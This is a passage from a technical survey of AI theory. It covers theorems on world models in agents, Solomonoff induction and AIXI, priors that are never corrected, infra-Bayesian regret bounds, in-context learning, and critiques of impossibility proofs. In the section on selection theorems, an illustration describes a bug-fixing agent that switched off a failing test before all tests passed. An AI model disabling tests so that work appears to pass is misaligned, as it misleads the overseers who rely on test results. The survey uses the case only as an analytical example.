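The guaranteed error shrinks as goals get longer, but by the formula it reaches 0.01 only at a depth of about 5,600. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 451 has the same guaranteed error as one with δ = 0.1 at depth 51. For rare events, the error is larger relative to the probability. When P = 0.01, the guaranteed error at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent's model may not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

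The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so with 25 attempts each there are at most about 50,000 questions to ask.

### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment of this size, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. These were the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

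| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

None of the agents satisfied the theorem's main assumption. At every depth they failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, and at that rate the formula gives no bound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, because after 500 steps an agent had tried each of the 100 state-action pairs only about 5 times on average, and asking about deeper goals hardly improved the recovered model.

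But each of these agents was built to estimate the transition probabilities from its exploration and plan with them. The experiment therefore tests only whether the procedure can recover such a model from the agent's choices, not whether agents acquire a model when nobody builds one in.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The argument fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals implies no bound on any individual transition probability. If an agent that wants the cup in its hand chooses to grip rather than push, the choice shows that gripping is at least as likely to work. But gripping and pushing might both work 1% of the time, or both 99%. Longer goals can be used to estimate how likely an action is to work, because they let the agent bet on the number of successes in 25 attempts.

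An agent trained for a single reward also reveals little about its environment, even if it plans far ahead. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, with S states and A actions, learning the optimal policy gives exactly S log₂ A bits of information to an observer who initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible. There are A^S policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but 1 in A^S of the environments, which amounts to log₂(A^S) = S log₂ A bits.

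With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy carries only 46 bits of information about the environment, while describing the environment takes 1,900 separate numbers. Writing down the policy also takes 46 bits, so everything in it is informative about the environment. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state. It applies only to optimal policies without memory or randomness, and it assumes that the observer has no prior reason to favour any action. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent represents the information.

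### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random. The estimate now comes from the value of k at which red becomes the more likely choice. The failure rate must be below 1/2, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose the light can achieve at least half the best possible success rate without any information about P. The guarantee is also weaker. For 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 instead of 0.105.

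Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "at most k successes in 25 attempts" covers many possible orders of success and failure, and the two halves of an either-or goal together cover all 2^25, or about 34 million. Offering the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures is enough to estimate P. If a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to a single success, but a single success to four failures in a row, P must be between 0.28 and 0.32. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

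The same theorem holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it seems because there is no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually make all 25 attempts, so it can carry out either half of the goal without knowing where it is. It needs to know P only to choose the light. It must know P for that choice because the goals refer to hidden states, and it may reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to the agent's observations, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

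### Selection theorems

Nayebi studies agents that observe their world only partially and whose goals refer to what they observe. The results are selection theorems, John Wentworth's term for theorems that infer an agent's internal structure from its performance. They assume only that the agent's average regret over a set of bets is low, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate.

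In each bet the agent predicts whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event is 80% likely, betting against it reduces the success rate from 80% to 20%, which is a regret of 0.75. An agent with an expected regret of 0.03 on this bet can choose wrongly at most 4% of the time. If the event is 51% likely, the same regret allows the agent to choose wrongly 76% of the time. Low regret therefore requires good predictions only for events that are clearly likely or clearly unlikely.

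These bets don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent bets the same way on an event with a probability of 60% as on one with 90%. Nayebi proves that one can estimate the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on each of many lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, it is at most 0.15.

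The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a bug-fixing agent sees that all tests have passed, but in half of such cases it earlier switched off a failing test. It must bet on whether the full test suite would pass. The probability is 90% if it left the tests alone and 10% if it switched one off. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 0.44. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

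Other consequences are weaker than their names suggest. One of them, informational modularity, is that when tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires, but a single undivided memory could keep them all. Another is that two agents with almost no regret on the same tasks have equivalent memories, provided that neither keeps any distinction the tasks don't require. Nayebi stresses that such theorems cannot show that an agent must make distinctions that the tasks never test.

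Another drawback of average regret is that it gives a weak guarantee when Nayebi uses it to recover transition probabilities in a fully observed environment with many states. The theorem limits the average error over all transitions to slightly more than the average regret, plus terms that shrink with the number of attempts. In an environment with 1,000 states, the average transition probability is 0.001, so a model that gives every transition a probability of zero has an average error of only 0.001. The theorem guarantees a better model than that only if the average regret is below 0.1%.

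### Competence in some places and not others

An agent's average failure rate doesn't show where it is competent, and its worst-case rate depends entirely on its weakest point. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent without memory can't keep its failure rate under any fixed level below 1 as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete a sub-goal once is less than 1% as likely to complete it 500 times in a row. For such an agent, asking about deeper goals is therefore not enough to make the guarantee in the 2025 theorem as tight as one likes.

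Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. Each of their goals has the agent choose between exactly r successes and exactly r+1. With N attempts, these are equally likely when the transition's probability P is (r+1)/(N+1), so each choice places P above or below one of a set of evenly spaced values. For 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.055, about half the earlier guarantee. The agent only has to do well on goals that test this transition. But to decide whether the transition qualifies, the auditor must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. The auditor can therefore use the method to check an agent's knowledge, but not to discover facts about the environment.

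They tried this in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

When an agent performs badly, we can infer less about its beliefs from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues show that one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good. If an agent keeps walking into a locked door, it may believe that the door is open, or it may know that the door is locked and plan badly.

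### Does the agent have a model, or only its policy?

These theorems concern what an observer could work out from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the right light for each of the 50,000 questions would pass the test, and anyone could calculate the transition probabilities from it. But the table would contain no separate model, and it would be useless for any goal it didn't list.

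A lookup table covering every goal would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of practical size that handled most goals well would need a more compact method, and the obvious one is to predict the effects of actions and use the predictions to plan. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to contain an internal model, but the argument depends on the agent's compressed size, which does not appear in any of the theorems.

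An agent may also know more than we can infer from its choices, for example if it has a good model but plans badly. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, their procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. They hope that human overseers could use such methods to check the plans of agents that understand their environment better than the overseers do. But the number of questions the procedure requires grows with the square of the number of states.

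Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this in one sense, since a general agent built without an explicit predictor must still learn how its environment works. It doesn't show that agents with an explicit predictor learn faster or perform better.

It also depends on requiring the agent to commit itself with its first action. If the robot could try the grip 100 times before flashing a light, it could learn P then instead of having to know it in advance. Software agents can often read the documentation or run the tests before deciding what to do, so Brooks's argument still partly applies to them.

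There is reason to expect language models to learn a good deal about the effects of actions. Zhu points out that their training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting an action's effects. But the 2025 theorem gives no guarantee for agents built on these models. A computer has far too many states to list, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. The agents' competence is also uneven, as METR's repeated runs showed. If an agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ rises to 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

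Certifying one transition at a time suits such agents better. A developer could measure what a command does in a test copy of the system, then check whether the agent's choices are consistent with the result. An agent might pass for a version-control command that appears in thousands of tutorials but fail for a company's own deployment script, so passing the first check would be no evidence about the second.

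## Agents defined by a universal prior

World-model theorems start with a capable agent and derive what it must have learned. Theorists have also defined an ideal agent whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment, and asked how well it would perform. Realizability then looks like a mild assumption, because it requires only that some program could generate what the agent observes. The resulting guarantees are strong for prediction but much weaker for action.

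### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of bits. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

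A universal prior predicts the next bit by comparing, among the programs that reproduce the data so far, the total weight of those that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats "01" for ever, and a 13-bit program prints only 1s after the tenth bit. The first program is 3 bits shorter, so it has 8 times the weight, and the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9.

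If the source is itself random, the method amounts to a Bayesian mixture of all computable probability distributions. Each distribution μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, as in the compression bounds. Suppose μ is the true source. The mixture then gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, however long the sequence. At each step, the squared difference between the two probabilities for the next bit is at most half the expected difference in loss. Adding up the steps gives a bound that *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) and *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) both present:

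expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total squared error is at most 347. The predicted probability can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times on average, even in an infinite sequence. If the source is deterministic, the method makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining weight while the true program keeps its weight of 2^(−1,000).

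Nothing here requires independent examples. The source may change over time, provided that a program describes how it changes.

The bound depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching computers changes K(μ) by at most the translator's length. That length can be large, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor choice of computer can make the bound arbitrarily large. The total error is still finite on any universal computer.

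### AIXI and Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent called AIXI. Each candidate environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that contradict its history, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. This expectation assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best actions as it learns more.

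Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights in 2007 to define the intelligence of any policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν), over all computable environments ν.

V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a 10-bit description has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this sum.

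*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a finite lookup table of AIXI's early actions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a high score doesn't require reasoning. The table can be finite because discounting makes later rewards negligible, but it would still be too large for anyone to write down.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) presents AIXI as the first complete theory of AI, one that reduces the field's conceptual problems to computational ones. But AIXI has problems that unlimited computation would not solve.

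### What it would take to run AIXI

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no algorithm can determine this in general. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but one never knows how close it is. AIXI is even harder to compute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that no algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action, although this is possible for a version that accepts nearly optimal actions.

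*Goedel Machines* describes Hutter's computable version as a response to this problem. This version considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. With l = 100, there are still about 10^30 such programs. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* mentions another computable variant, the Speed Prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length.

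Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a set of decision trees that predict the next bit from recent ones. A fast algorithm can calculate the Bayesian mixture over these trees exactly. To plan, the agent randomly samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. It learned several small games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, from experience alone. But its guarantee holds only if some tree in the set describes the environment, so it lacks the generality that justified AIXI.

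### Priors that experience never corrects

Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference computer can make an agent fail completely, although it adds only a fixed number of errors for a predictor. They take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after any departure. They then build a new prior with weight 1/2 on ν and weight ε/2 on the original mixture.

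While the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% certain that any departure from π would be a disaster. It expects departing to earn less than 0.01, so it keeps following π for as long as it expects π to earn more than that. If the task is to predict random-looking bits and π gets a third of them right, AIXI will also get a third right, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

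This prior corresponds to a computer that needs only 7 extra bits to run any program for the original one. The same change would add at most 7 to the bound on errors for Solomonoff's predictor. A predictor learns the right answer after every wrong guess, but an agent does not find out what reward its rejected actions would have brought.

In another construction, the agent lives for m steps and has two actions. Every program for the new computer begins with m extra bits, and the t-th bit determines whether the computer swaps the two actions at step t. Because all settings of these bits have equal weight, the agent predicts the same outcomes whichever actions it takes, so every policy is optimal.

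Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the computer in the same way. An AIXI built for one computer can score close to the minimum when measured on another, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. This is because, for any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy full reward forever and the rival none from the point where their actions first differ.

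These priors are contrived, but it is hard to rule them out by choosing a natural computer. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define one by how easily computers simulate each other, but the definition turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translator to some reference computer still leaves the reference to be chosen. The underlying mechanism isn't contrived, because any Bayesian agent that expects an action to be disastrous has a reason never to test that belief.

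### Traps

Sometimes such a belief is true. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0, with no way back. A second environment swaps the doors. An agent that goes left with probability q has an expected regret over T steps of (1−q)T in the first environment and qT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them. No agent can therefore have regret that grows more slowly than T in every computable environment.

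Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume that the environment resets after each episode, so a mistake affects only one episode. Optimism under uncertainty is sensible in that setting but reckless when mistakes are permanent. Hutter proved that, even without resets, an ideal Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in MDPs where it can always return to any state, provided it plans further and further ahead.

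A weaker goal is for an agent's value to converge to the optimum. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent achieves this in every computable environment. Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration, converges on average over time, and AIXI does not. But this criterion compares the agent at each step with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file may be doing as well as anyone could without the file. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet the criterion by entering traps, and that BayesExp must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

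### An agent inside the world it models

The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth requires its prior to give the true environment positive weight, a condition called a "grain of truth". AIXI's hypothesis class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute for a world with a second AIXI to belong to this class, so the theorem does not apply to such a world.

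Meulemans and colleagues explain why it is hard to add the missing hypotheses. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each plans a best response to its list. Player 1's best response may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from player 1's list, and so on.

The reflective oracle, introduced in 2015 by Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, avoids this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle reports whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, prints 1 with a probability above a given number. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong, but the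 oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly the number in the question. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is consistent. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, and that AIXI-like agents with access to one can have each other in their hypothesis classes.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It keeps a Bayesian mixture over policies it might be following and picks the action that would be best if it then continued as the mixture predicts, so it doesn't need to search through future plans. Catt and colleagues argued that it would converge to AIXI, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that their proof used unjustified assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known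 Games* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to include Self-AIXI's policy in the agent's own hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this is not enough. For some reference computer and some computable environment, an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best response to its beliefs, because it never tests a pessimistic belief. *A Model-Free Universal AI* repairs the convergence result by making the agent occasionally act at random, which an agent should avoid near a trap.

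Meulemans and colleagues drop the boundary between agent and environment. Their agent has a single mixture over "universes", programs that generate both its actions and its observations. They prove that a predictor exists whose hypothesis class includes universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They also prove that its predictions converge to the truth in all of these universes, although nobody can run this predictor either.

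An embedded agent treats its own choices as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's move as fixed should defect, since defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The embedded agent expects the copy to make the same move it does, so it cooperates to get 3 points rather than 1. Philosophers have long disagreed about which reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues concede that treating choices as evidence can make untested pessimism worse, because the agent may take any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

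An agent inside the world also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in a market where a statement pays 1 if it is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit.

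### Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly right

An agent that is smaller than its world cannot have an exact description of that world among its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, therefore allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. A hypothesis gives a set of permitted probability distributions for each action, without specifying which will apply. The agent judges an action by its expected result under the worst of these distributions. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors. It knows that people block the first on 30% of trips, but it knows only that they block the second on somewhere between 0% and 60%. In the worst case, the robot gets through the first corridor on 70% of trips and the second on 40%, so it takes the first.

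Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds of this kind for repeated choices between actions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. One of their theorems assumes the following:

- There are S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each.
- Each hypothesis gives a convex set of permitted distributions over the reward and next state, for each step, state and action.
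- At least one hypothesis is true, in that the environment always stays within its sets. The environment may otherwise behave as it likes, and may even react to the agent's past behaviour to do harm.
- Under at least one permitted behaviour of the environment, the expected reward still to come in an episode is never more than 1.

Regret here is the shortfall from the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Some algorithm then has a total regret of order

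H √(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this comes to about 632√T, so the average shortfall per episode falls to 0.1 after about 40 million episodes.

This assumption is weaker than realizability, since a hypothesis can be incomplete as long as it is true. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does nearly as well as the best of their guarantees. But the guarantee is very weak if the hypothesis rules out very little. The theorem also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it does not cover traps.

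The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, but *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient one for a special case. In this case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis imposes linear constraints on the average outcome of each action. A further condition rules out constraints that barely touch the ball of outcomes. A polynomial-time learner then has regret of order √T, again apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when given their notes. Small changes to the setting can make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

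Experiments are at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built for problems without states. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty.

### Are language models Bayesian predictors?

Language models also predict sequences from many different sources. They can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model infers what the examples have in common and uses that to predict what comes next.

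Next-token loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal the true conditional probabilities of the text. If the text comes from a mixture of sources, these match the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior is the sources' frequencies. Suppose each training document records flips of one coin. Half the coins land heads 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. A perfectly trained model gives heads a probability of 50% at first, 82% after one head and 89% after two.

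The argument used for Solomonoff induction also limits the excess loss from not knowing which source produced the data. With N equally common sources, the total excess loss is at most ln N nats. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of this form, (ln N)/τ nats per token for a context of τ tokens. For a million sources and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.014 nats per token.

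Xie and colleagues tested their account on small artificial datasets in which each document has a hidden theme. Both transformers and an older kind of recurrent network learned from examples in the prompt. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where giving no examples worked better than giving a few. GPT-3 assigns higher probability to sequences with short formulas, which also fits the Bayesian account if the prior favours simplicity. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to instil such a prior directly by training networks on the output of random programs. Larger networks came closer to the ideal predictor.

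Other results count against the account, at least in its strict form. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues found that several large language models violated a consistency condition that Bayesian predictors must meet. If a Bayesian predictor is given one more example, drawn from its own predictions, its average prediction afterwards must equal its current one. In the coin example, the predicted chance of heads after one head is 82%. A second head would raise it to 89% and a tail would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities of 82% and 18%, these average to 82%.

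In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems. When training used few distinct problems, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian whose prior covered only those problems. With enough variety, they also solved new problems, to which such a prior would assign zero probability. In effect, they had acquired a broader prior than their training data justified. A theory of ideal prediction doesn't explain this useful behaviour.

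Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones hardly reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. This fits the idea that examples mainly help the model recognise a familiar task, but not the idea that the model learns the task from the labels.

Another account is that transformers run a learning algorithm on the prompt. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of simplified attention can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Both accounts can be true, because gradient descent can be the mechanism by which a transformer approximates the Bayesian answer to a regression problem.

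The Bayesian account is therefore a good first approximation for prompts that resemble the training text, but it gives no guarantee for other prompts. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train networks that reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior in a changing world.

Even an ideal predictor can go wrong when it acts, as Pedro Ortega and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose the training data show experts opening a door, always knowing which of two keys fits. A model without that information picks a key at random, and its choice becomes part of the context for its next prediction. Because the chosen key always fitted in the training data, the model then predicts with certainty that the door will open. To avoid this, the model must either treat its own actions differently from an expert's or train on the results of its own choices.

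## Theorems said to show that AI must fail

AIXI is so general that no computer can run it. Theorems from computer science or statistics are the basis of several well-known arguments that ordinary AI systems must also fall short at human-like behaviour, truthfulness, safety or mathematics. Most of the theorems are correct, but each conclusion needs a further step that the proof doesn't include.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

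In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI system people build in the short run is at best a decoy. The technology news site Computable reported this to mean that machine learning will never have enough computing power to reach human-level intelligence.

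The theorem concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample situations and what people do in them. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds to new situations in a human-like way slightly more often than a random choice of behaviour. The margin over chance may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some power of their size n. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

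The proof connects it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples that are each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label, the task is to decide whether some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always do this.

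Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. The program must beat chance if a perfect program exists, and cannot otherwise. The test would show which case holds, because a program that is right 60% of the time is easy to tell from a coin toss. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such method can exist.

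Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the strings in this argument need not have anything to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but in their proof the examples can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything that a short program can compute, which Leslie Valiant had already made clear in the 1980s.

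Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the argument, because the same proof works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of the ImageNet photographs. It would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even show this for telling whether an image is darker than a fixed level. Written language is another example, since trained language models beat random guessing by far more than the theorem requires. Intractability is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so one success doesn't strictly refute it, but it suggests that human text is far from the worst case.

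Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions make the engineer's task easier, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that the conditions also make the engineer's task harder, because they require the engineer's method to work for every distribution.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Some of that behaviour may be as hard to learn as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, because people can carry out any algorithm. But they would need pen and paper to compute a hash, and learning may become easier if their notes are part of the data, as it does for parity. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner that fails on arbitrary data may still do well on the data people produce.

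Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is feasible to learn. Later work still cites the theorem as a reason why AI cannot scale to human cognition, but Guerzhoy's objection still holds, so the theorem doesn't settle whether learning such behaviour is feasible.

### Do language models have to make things up?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. Their proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century method. They number all possible language models, in every state of training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer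 to each question must also differ from the answers of all lower-numbered models, then model 7, for example, is wrong on every question from the seventh onwards.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

But the correct answers in this proof depend on what the models say, unlike the answers to most real questions, such as what the capital of France is. For every model, we can imagine a set of correct answers that it would get wrong, but this doesn't mean it gets the actual ones wrong. A few real questions do work like those in the proof. If someone asks a model "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong, but a person can't answer it correctly either.

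A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions but still be wrong very rarely. Suppose it answers every question of up to 1,000 words correctly and every longer one incorrectly. If one in a million of the questions it is asked is longer than that, its error rate is one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply to the diagonal argument.

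Xu and colleagues note two exceptions. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and their main theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information from a database or another tool as well as from training examples.

Research on how often models make things up is more informative. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a model that gives every text some probability will obviously produce a falsehood occasionally, so they prove a lower bound on the rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result by relating generating false statements to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

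Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. One can use a language model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test the judge on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half randomly chosen false ones. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

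The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- If the judge accepts a tenth of all false statements, each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model produces.
- If the judge rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, a calibrated model must give a tenth of its probability to rejected statements. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest goes to false ones.

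A model cannot judge whether an answer is correct when the facts are arbitrary and absent from its training data, as some people's birthdays are. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how often this happens. If a randomly chosen training example is removed and it was the only one that gave a particular person's birthday, the remaining data doesn't include that birthday. The share of birthday examples that are the only one for that person therefore estimates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen.

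If this share is 20%, a base model should be wrong on about 20% of birthday questions or more. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms from that figure. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, minus δ. This bound is nearly the best possible, since some calibrated algorithm errs on only about 20% of the questions. With 10,000 examples, the correction exceeds 90 percentage points, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees no errors at all.

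The theorem assumes that the answers are random and independent, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Many facts are easier to guess. For example, where a person grew up often indicates their native language. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these last two assumptions fail.

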